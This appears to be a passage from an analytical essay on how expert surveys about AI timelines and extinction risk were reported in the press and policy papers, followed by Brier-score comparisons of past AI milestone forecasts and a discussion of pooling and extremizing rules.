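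The number hadn't changed since 2016, so it can't explain the change in tone. ChatGPT's release in between seems the most likely reason, though no one has tested this. The survey paper's abstract had also changed, from being entirely about dates in 2016 to including extinction in 2023.

Some of the new articles misreported the figure. Gizmodo wrote of a 5% chance that AI would "become uncontrollable and wipe out humanity", but the question about losing control had a median answer of 10%. Semafor reported that nearly 58% of researchers "agreed" AI could have catastrophic consequences. The 58% were those who put the chance at 5% or more, and many of the rest gave smaller chances. IFLScience's *Many artificial intelligence researchers think there's a chance AI could destroy humanity* called the 5% a mean, but the mean for an extremely bad outcome was 9%.

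Catacora (2024) also put the later date, 2116, in the title of *AI Experts Predict 50% Chance that AI Will Automate All Human Jobs*, an article for Allwork.Space, a site about the future of work. The article presented the date as a sign of how fast AI was advancing, because it was 48 years earlier than in the previous survey.

The paper came out in a journal in October 2025, and the same answers became news again. *AI Experts Predict Human-Level Intelligence Could Arrive by 2047*, an article on the payments and finance site PYMNTS, said researchers had released the survey "this month", without mentioning that respondents had completed it two years earlier. It also called the survey the largest of AI experts to date, although O'Donovan and colleagues had published one 53% larger that year. It cited the FAOL forecast of 2116 as evidence of "a long lag between technical feasibility and societal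 transformation", but FAOL doesn't measure that lag.

### In policy papers and guides

RAND, a research organization that advises the US government, published *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* in April 2026. Its summary gives 2047 first, with the 13-year shift since 2022, and then 2116, and a footnote gives the 69-year gap between the two dates. But the "key findings" in the chapter on forecasting methods include only the HLMI date. The gap comes a few paragraphs later under "limitations", where the review defines HLMI as the ability to do *most* human professions as well as a typical person. Müller and Bostrom's survey used that wording, which makes the gap look easier to explain than it is, because doing most professions clearly requires less than doing all of them.

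Language models wrote most of the review's first draft, and the researchers checked and revised it. If models tend to reproduce the figure they have seen most often, drafting with them could strengthen any existing preference for one figure. That is only a guess, since human authors made the same choice in Adamczewski's sample.

RAND advises officials to prepare for a range of scenarios, including early ones, rather than plan around a single date, the way defense planners prepare for a war they consider unlikely.

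*Shrinking AGI timelines*, a guide from the career advice group 80,000 Hours, is more open about its choice. It gives the HLMI dates first, then mentions that researchers gave "much longer estimates" for all occupations. It discounts those estimates because respondents may have been picturing jobs reserved for humans, such as priests, or not thinking carefully. A note adds that "all tasks" is more relevant to when AI might speed up research. The table at the end gives only a 25% chance by about 2032, under the heading "AGI".

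The guide's example for occupations gives a 20% chance of full automation of labor (FAOL) by 2079, but in Adamczewski's rerun of the published method, the chance reaches 20% in 2051. The 2079 date would fit a median curve better, while the HLMI dates beside it match the mean curve. Part of the contrast between the FAOL and HLMI dates may therefore come from pooling the answers differently.

This table shows what several of these writers put first and how they treated the alternative.

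| Writer or outlet | First figure | Alternative |
|---|---|---|
| World Economic Forum, June 2017 | 2051 for all tasks | 2136 for all jobs, in the same sentence |
| World Economic Forum, July 2017 | 120 years for all jobs | 45 years for all tasks, in the same sentence |
| Grace, on dates | 2059 for HLMI | FAOL mentioned, but without a new date |
| Grace, on risk | Median of 5% | 48% at 10% or more, 25% at zero |
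| Harari and colleagues | Half at 10% or more | None |
| PYMNTS | 2047 | 2116, as a lag in society |
| *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, summary | 2047 | 2116, as requiring deployment |
| 80,000 Hours | Early 2030s (25%) and 2047 (50%) | Later dates, with reasons to doubt them |

### Why these numbers?

The order of results in the abstract explains much of which number reaches the headlines. Grace and colleagues put tasks before jobs in 2017 and again for the 2023 round, and most writers who gave both dates kept that order. Writers who dropped or explained away one of the dates chose the jobs date. But order doesn't explain every case. TechFunnel and the World Economic Forum's July article both put the 120 years first. Kingman did too, although that sentence is so close to the Forum's that the two probably count as one decision. Order explains the 5% headlines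 even less well, because the 2023 abstract doesn't contain the median. For the whole sample, it gives only the share of respondents who put the chance at 10% or more. The journalists must have found the 5% further down in the paper or in each other's articles.

HLMI also sounds more like AGI than FAOL does, which clearly matters to people who write about AGI. RAND's review defines AGI in terms it calls similar to HLMI, and 80,000 Hours lists the HLMI date as a forecast of AGI. This resemblance explains less about the press in 2017, when many of the stories were about work. KUOW and InsideHook were writing about jobs, so the survey's 120-year forecast for jobs was the more relevant one, but they used the forecast for tasks. They were probably following the order of the abstract, preferring the nearer date, or reading quickly.

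A nearer date is attractive in a headline because 2047 falls within most readers' lifetimes and 2116 doesn't. A large change since the last survey is also attractive, but in 2023 the nearer date had changed less. The HLMI date, 2047, had moved 13 years, while the FAOL date, 2116, had moved 48. PYMNTS and RAND's review both chose the HLMI date and emphasized its smaller shift. Catacora chose the FAOL date, with its bigger shift, though a site about work had reason to pick the jobs date anyway.

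"Half of researchers" has an advantage of its own, because readers can picture half the engineers on a plane more easily than a median. The phrase was still available in 2023, when 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance on the question about losing control, but the January headlines used the 5% figure instead. The reason may simply be that 5% is shorter, since "half of researchers" has to be followed by a second number.

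People first suspect that writers choose the number that suits their purpose, but this explanation is the hardest to prove. Harari and colleagues wanted AI companies to slow down, and they used the more frightening of the two statistics. The book's website has a similar aim and also leaves out the 5% median. But it uses the older 48%, although a campaigner looking for the highest share could have used the 51% from 2023. Only 80,000 Hours explains its choice. The others published the number they chose without saying which ones they had considered.

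Researchers could separate some of these explanations by asking science journalists to write headlines from summaries of the same results. The summaries would differ only in whether tasks or jobs come first and whether HLMI is called "AGI". Assigning some journalists to write for a careers page and others for an opinion column would test whether the purpose of the article affects the headline.

### The critics and Grace's reply

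Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* collected objections to the 5% headlines. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, had declined to take part. He thought many questions reflected an "AI-doomer" perspective, and objected that some required respondents to assume HLMI would be built. Tim van Erven of the University of Amsterdam took part and regretted it, because the survey's questions about extinction didn't specify how it would happen. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a communications researcher, described unease in the field about the influence of effective altruism, whose supporters had helped fund AI Impacts. Margaret Mitchell of the AI company Hugging Face pointed out that the survey left out the main conferences on AI ethics.

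The results answer some of these criticisms. Only the question about five outcomes assumes HLMI, and the direct questions about extinction, which don't, had medians just as high. The question about losing control names a mechanism, as van Erven wanted, and its median was higher. Mitchell's point is harder to dismiss, since people who study present-day harms might well give different answers, and the survey can't show whether they would.

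Dietterich also doubted that most respondents had analyzed the risks carefully. Grace largely agrees, writing in the AI Impacts FAQ that the forecasts are too rough to justify acting on the exact numbers. Grace still considers them useful because many people had assumed that nobody working in AI was worried about extinction, and the survey shows otherwise. For that purpose, it makes little difference whether a headline uses 5% or "half of researchers".

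Grace answers the charge of bias by saying that money for such surveys has been easy to find, so the team has little reason to please its funders. Grace also told *Scientific American* that the team's own beliefs were "more all over the place than people think". Half the respondents answered questions about everyday risks, such as misinformation and inequality, before the survey mentioned extinction.

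Grace accepts one complaint about how people repeat the results, that "risk of extinction" can mislead when the questions also covered disempowerment. Semafor and Gizmodo both mentioned only extinction in their headlines. Harari and colleagues kept the longer wording, despite their dramatic airplane analogy.

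## Whether later events favour one choice over another

Nobody can score the forecasts for 2047 or 2116 yet, but ESPAI's respondents also forecast dozens of narrower milestones, and enough of these have happened to test the survey's choices.

Such a test needs events with known outcomes, forecasts of the same events under each answer format or pooling rule, and a scoring rule that turns each forecast and outcome into a number. The usual choice is the Brier score. If someone gives an event probability *p*, and *o* is 1 if it happens and 0 if it doesn't, the penalty is

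(p − o)².

The score is the average penalty over all the events, so lower is better. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25.

Suppose Ana gives a 30% chance that a robot cook will exist by 2035 and an 80% chance that a robot gardener will. By 2035 there is a robot cook but no robot gardener. Ana's penalties are 0.7² = 0.49 and 0.8² = 0.64, which average to a score of about 0.57. That is much worse than the 0.25 Ana would have scored by answering 50% both times.

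A fair test has to count both the milestones that machines reached by the deadline and those they did not. Scoring only the milestones they reached would always favour whoever gave the higher probabilities.

### The 2016 milestones, ten years on

The 2016 survey is the best one for comparing answer formats. Its ten-year mark passed in mid-2026, and AI Impacts published the median answers in both formats for all 32 of the survey's narrow milestones, from folding laundry to winning at poker.

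The two formats can be compared directly for 24 of the milestones, because ten years was one of the median dates from people who named years. The people who gave probabilities were less confident about 15 of these milestones, equally confident about five and more confident about four. After checking ten milestones, Levermore (2023), who scored some of these forecasts, had doubted that the probability format consistently produced later forecasts. Across all 24, it generally did, with several exceptions.

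Alexander's June 2023 essay *Through a Glass Darkly* lists when AI reached each milestone. The table below compares some of those dates with the years when each format reached 50%, interpolating linearly between median answers where necessary. The date for the Putnam, an undergraduate mathematics contest, comes from DeepSeek's November 2025 report that its DeepSeekMath-V2 model had scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 problems, when the best human score was 90.

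| Milestone | 50% date, people who named years | 50% date, people who gave probabilities | Reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group images of unfamiliar objects | 2020 or 2021 | 2026 | 2021 |
| Learn to sort very long lists | 2021 | 2026 | 2022 |
| Answer simple factual questions | 2021 | 2026 | 2022 |
| Write a good high school history essay | 2023 | 2036 | 2023 |
| Explain a computer's moves in a game | 2026 | about 2033 | 2022 |
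| Transcribe speech in noisy places | 2026 | before 2026 | 2022 |
| Match the best Putnam contestants | 2051 | 2066 | 2025 |

The year format was closer in every row except speech transcription. This is weak evidence in its favour, because the table includes only events that have already happened.

Alexander judged that AI had reached 11 of the 32 milestones by mid-2023. The other 21 are harder to settle, so this table gives Brier scores for the ten-year forecasts under the two extreme assumptions. For the eight milestones without a direct comparison, the table interpolates linearly between neighboring answers, or uses 90% if the 90% date had already passed.

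| What the score counts | People who named years | People who gave probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Only the 11 milestones reached by mid-2023 | 0.15 | 0.28 |
| All 32, if no others were reached by mid-2026 | 0.28 | 0.22 |
| All 32, if every one was reached by mid-2026 | 0.24 | 0.40 |

The year format does much better if only the 11 successes are scored, but worse if every other milestone is counted as a failure. Neither approach is right, because AI had also matched the best Putnam contestants by 2025. Which format did better therefore depends on which of the other milestones count as achieved.

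The most impressive successes barely affect the comparison. Both groups gave the Putnam milestone well under a 10% chance within ten years, so both take nearly the same penalty. Phone banking matters much more, because people who named years gave it a 90% chance within ten years and people who gave probabilities gave it 40%. Counting it as reached would close almost half of the gap in the middle row. Also counting laundry folding and beating novices at half of all Atari games after 20 minutes of practice would put the year format ahead. All three are hard to judge. The phone system, for example, has to handle one-off requests "without annoying customers more than humans".

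### Two earlier verdicts on the 2016 forecasts

Alexander found no bias toward early or late dates in the 2016 forecasts. By Alexander's count, six milestones came before the median date and six came after it, though the essay's table seems to show seven or eight late ones. Almost all the dates are medians from people who named years, so the result applies only to the year format.

Levermore also used only the year format, and gave it a Brier score of 0.21 as of February 2023. Dividing the predicted waits by 1.2, which makes every date earlier, would have worsened the score to 0.24, and multiplying them by 1.2 would have worsened it to 0.25. So the year format's dates were about right on average at that point, and later dates would have done slightly worse.

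Answering 31% for every milestone would have matched the researchers' score of 0.21, because Levermore judged that AI had reached 10 of the 32, although nobody could have known that percentage in advance. When Levermore randomly shuffled the forecasts among the milestones, they scored much worse, at 0.31, which suggests that the researchers knew something about which tasks were easier. But Levermore shuffled them only once and used a method that rounded probabilities down, so small differences between these scores mean little.

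### The 2022 and 2023 forecasts

The forecasts in the next survey, in 2022, were much less accurate. Alexander found that nine of the same milestones came earlier than the median forecasts and none came later. Eight of the nine came before the date by which respondents had given them only a 10% chance of happening. AI had reached some of them before the survey began. For example, the program Pluribus beat professional poker players in 2019, but respondents put that milestone in 2027.

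A respondent who saw an old achievement on the list might reasonably have assumed the question meant something harder. ChatGPT is a cleaner test because it came out about three months after the survey closed. AI Impacts' judges decided it met five more milestones, which respondents had expected to be four to ten years away.

Between 2016 and 2022, the median milestone date moved three years later, even though AI was improving quickly. The simplest explanation is that people predict similar waiting times whenever they are asked. "About five years" was a good answer for many language tasks in 2016 but a bad one in 2022, so the apparent accuracy of an answer format depends partly on when the survey took place. The 2022 dates look like year-format medians, since most are a round number of years away, and even these were too late. A format that tends to give later dates would probably have done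 worse.

The 2023 survey's forecast was also far too late for its open mathematics problem, which a machine had to solve "without more input from humans". The pooled 50% date was 2050, but Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026) reports that in September 2026, 24 years earlier, OpenAI published an AI-generated solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the Millennium Prize problems the survey had named as examples.

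The article also describes a dispute over credit for the method, which leaves some doubt about whether the result meets the condition on human input. LEAP's version of the question avoids this problem because it also counts AI that substantially helps to solve a Millennium Prize problem. In 2025, the median expert in the study by Murphy and colleagues gave a 60% chance of this happening by 2040. If the Navier–Stokes result counts, the penalty for that forecast will be only 0.4² = 0.16, because the Brier score does not depend on how long before 2040 the event happened.

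Grace and colleagues published the 2050 date only for both formats combined, but anyone could split it by format using their anonymized data. A 50% date gives the event an even chance of happening by then, so one early arrival is compatible with a sensible forecast, though nine out of nine are harder to explain that way.

### Why this may not carry over to all tasks or all jobs

The earlier dates have been more accurate for language and mathematics. If the same researchers' forecasts are too late for everything, the year format's 2040 for HLMI is a better guess than the probability format's 2057, and the 2047 forecast for HLMI is a better guess than the 2116 forecast for FAOL. But there are good reasons not to assume that all their forecasts are too late.

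The milestones are not independent. Writing essays, answering questions, explaining game moves and writing simple code all depended on progress in language models, and one product accounted for five successes. Anyone who underestimated language models in 2022 was bound to be wrong about most of these. Counting nine milestones reached early as nine separate pieces of evidence therefore makes the pattern look much stronger than it is.

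Completion dates are also uncertain. Alexander's 2016 table lists speech transcription and making video from a new angle as done, while the 2022 table lists both as not done. Levermore judged in early 2023 that AI couldn't yet write a good enough history essay, but Alexander judged a few months later that it could. ESPAI also defines a task as feasible once a leading lab could do it within a year if it tried, so the true date may be well before any public demonstration.

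Most importantly, easy milestones are reached first, but HLMI requires even the hardest one. Levermore found that progress was faster than expected in text and coding but slower in robotics and game playing. In both 2016 and 2022, researchers ranked Angry Birds among the earliest milestones, but AI had still not reached it by mid-2023. For the 2022 list as a whole, Alexander found a correlation of only 0.1 to 0.2 between the expected and actual order of the milestones. If researchers predict some tasks too late and others too early, the date when AI can do every task depends on the ones they predicted too early, which a list of early successes leaves out.

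The job questions help even less. In 2016, both formats gave truck driving a 50% chance of being fully automatable within ten years, so the outcome for that job can't favor either format. For AI researcher, the year format put a 10% chance of full automation 25 years away, in 2041. AI's success at narrow tasks also can't show whether respondents were wrong about jobs or thought of a job as more than a set of tasks.

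### How recent forecasts have done

Newer surveys have shorter deadlines and clearer outcomes. *AI 2025 Forecasts* (Dean and Lifland, 2025) describes one that collected forecasts from 421 people between November 30, 2024 and January 20, 2025. Epoch AI later compared the median forecasts with the results at the end of 2025.

| Question | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research problems; human experts score 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
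| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software) | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the country's most important problem | 2% | about 0.6% |

The benchmark forecasts were good, except for one clear underestimate. OpenAI announced its o3 model while the survey was open, raising the best FrontierMath score from 2% to 24%, so some respondents could take that result into account. Revenue was almost twice the forecast.

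The survey also asked whether OpenAI would raise its official risk ratings for its own models. The median forecasts were 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for the ability to act autonomously, and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. All three ratings rose, so the median forecasts had a Brier score of about 0.26, slightly worse than forecasting 50% for each.

These respondents were not typical researchers. Most came through a newsletter and social media, and half expected HLMI by 2030. Yet those who did were about as accurate as those who expected it later. Epoch AI points out that someone can expect benchmark scores to rise quickly and still think HLMI is far off, because they don't believe benchmarks measure what matters. One year of results therefore does little to show whose HLMI date is better.

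Experts and superforecasters have mostly underestimated the speed of AI progress. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* cites a September 2025 paper in which the institute found that both groups underestimated progress on three tests: MATH (competition problems), MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) and QuALITY (understanding long texts).

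The same post gives a newer example. Between November 20 and December 20, 2025, LEAP asked experts to forecast the best score on the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test. The median forecast was 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had reached 33%. A reader noted that the section had only 15 problems, of which GPT-5.2 solved five. Earlier models had solved three between them, though no single model had solved more than one.

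LEAP's forecasts of task length look similar. Besides dating the eight-hour milestone, panelists in the April and May 2026 wave forecast the longest software tasks that an AI model would complete with 80% success by the end of the year. The median forecasts were 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for the public. The longest was 1.5 hours when the survey opened. On May 8, before the survey closed, METR put a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model at 3 hours and 6 minutes, with more than seven months left for further progress, as the Forecasting Research Institute notes. The public's median forecast was therefore already too low, since the longest length reached by the end of the year can't be less than one reached in May.

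### What tournaments show about pooling

ESPAI's milestones provide little evidence about pooling rules, because the published results don't score the mean and the median side by side. In 2023, respondents who gave probabilities for FAOL within 20 years had a mean of 12% and a median of 2%. If FAOL arrives by then, the squared-error penalty is about 0.77 for the mean and 0.96 for the median. If it doesn't, the penalties are about 0.014 and 0.0004. The mean has the better expected score whenever the true chance is above 7%, halfway between the two forecasts. A run of milestones reached earlier than expected would therefore favor the mean, at least for the years in which it lies above the median.

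Researchers can test pooling rules against outcomes in forecasting tournaments, where hundreds of questions resolve within months. In 2021, Jaime Sevilla compared pooling rules on 899 resolved yes-or-no questions from Metaculus. With more weight on recent forecasts, the mean, the median and the geometric mean of odds all had Brier scores close to 0.12, and the geometric mean of odds did slightly better than the other two. Pushing its results away from 50% improved its score to about 0.11.

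That last step, called extremizing, raises the pooled odds to a power greater than 1. A power of 2 turns a forecast of 70% (odds of 7 to 3) into about 84% (49 to 9), and a forecast of 30% into about 16%. In 2014, Satopää and colleagues tested a rule of this kind on forecasts of 69 geopolitical events by more than 1,300 forecasters, and found that it beat several common ways of averaging.

Baron and colleagues gave two reasons the same year why combined forecasts fall too close to 50%. Random errors push a plain average toward 50%, because an answer near 0% or 100% has room to err in only one direction. Each forecaster also holds back because they know only part of the evidence. If ten people have ten different reasons to expect an event and each says 70%, someone who knew all ten reasons would be much more confident. The first reason applies mainly to the mean, but the second also applies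 to the median and the geometric mean of odds.

Extremizing would not change ESPAI's headline 50% dates, because a probability of 50% has odds of 1, and 1 raised to any power is still 1. The rest of the curve would become steeper. With a power of 2, the 10% date would move to the year that now has a 25% chance, so HLMI's 10% date would move from 2027 to later than 2031.

It is doubtful that extremizing would improve the forecast. It works best when people have different pieces of information, but AI researchers draw on much the same public evidence. If they share a mistake, extremizing makes the group more confident in that mistake. Tournament organizers can also use hundreds of past results to choose how strongly to extremize, but no survey has hundreds of resolved forecasts made decades ahead. Tournament forecasters revise their answers as news arrives, while an ESPAI respondent answers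 once, in a few minutes.

AI also seems harder to forecast than most tournament subjects. Alexander reports an analysis by Vasco Grilo of 1,373 resolved Metaculus questions, 56 of them about AI. Metaculus beat a simple formula based on past frequencies by 1.25 points on all questions, but by only 0.88 points on the AI questions. The AI questions may simply have been harder. Even so, the tournament differences between pooling rules are tiny compared with the researchers' errors on ESPAI's milestones, which were sometimes decades.
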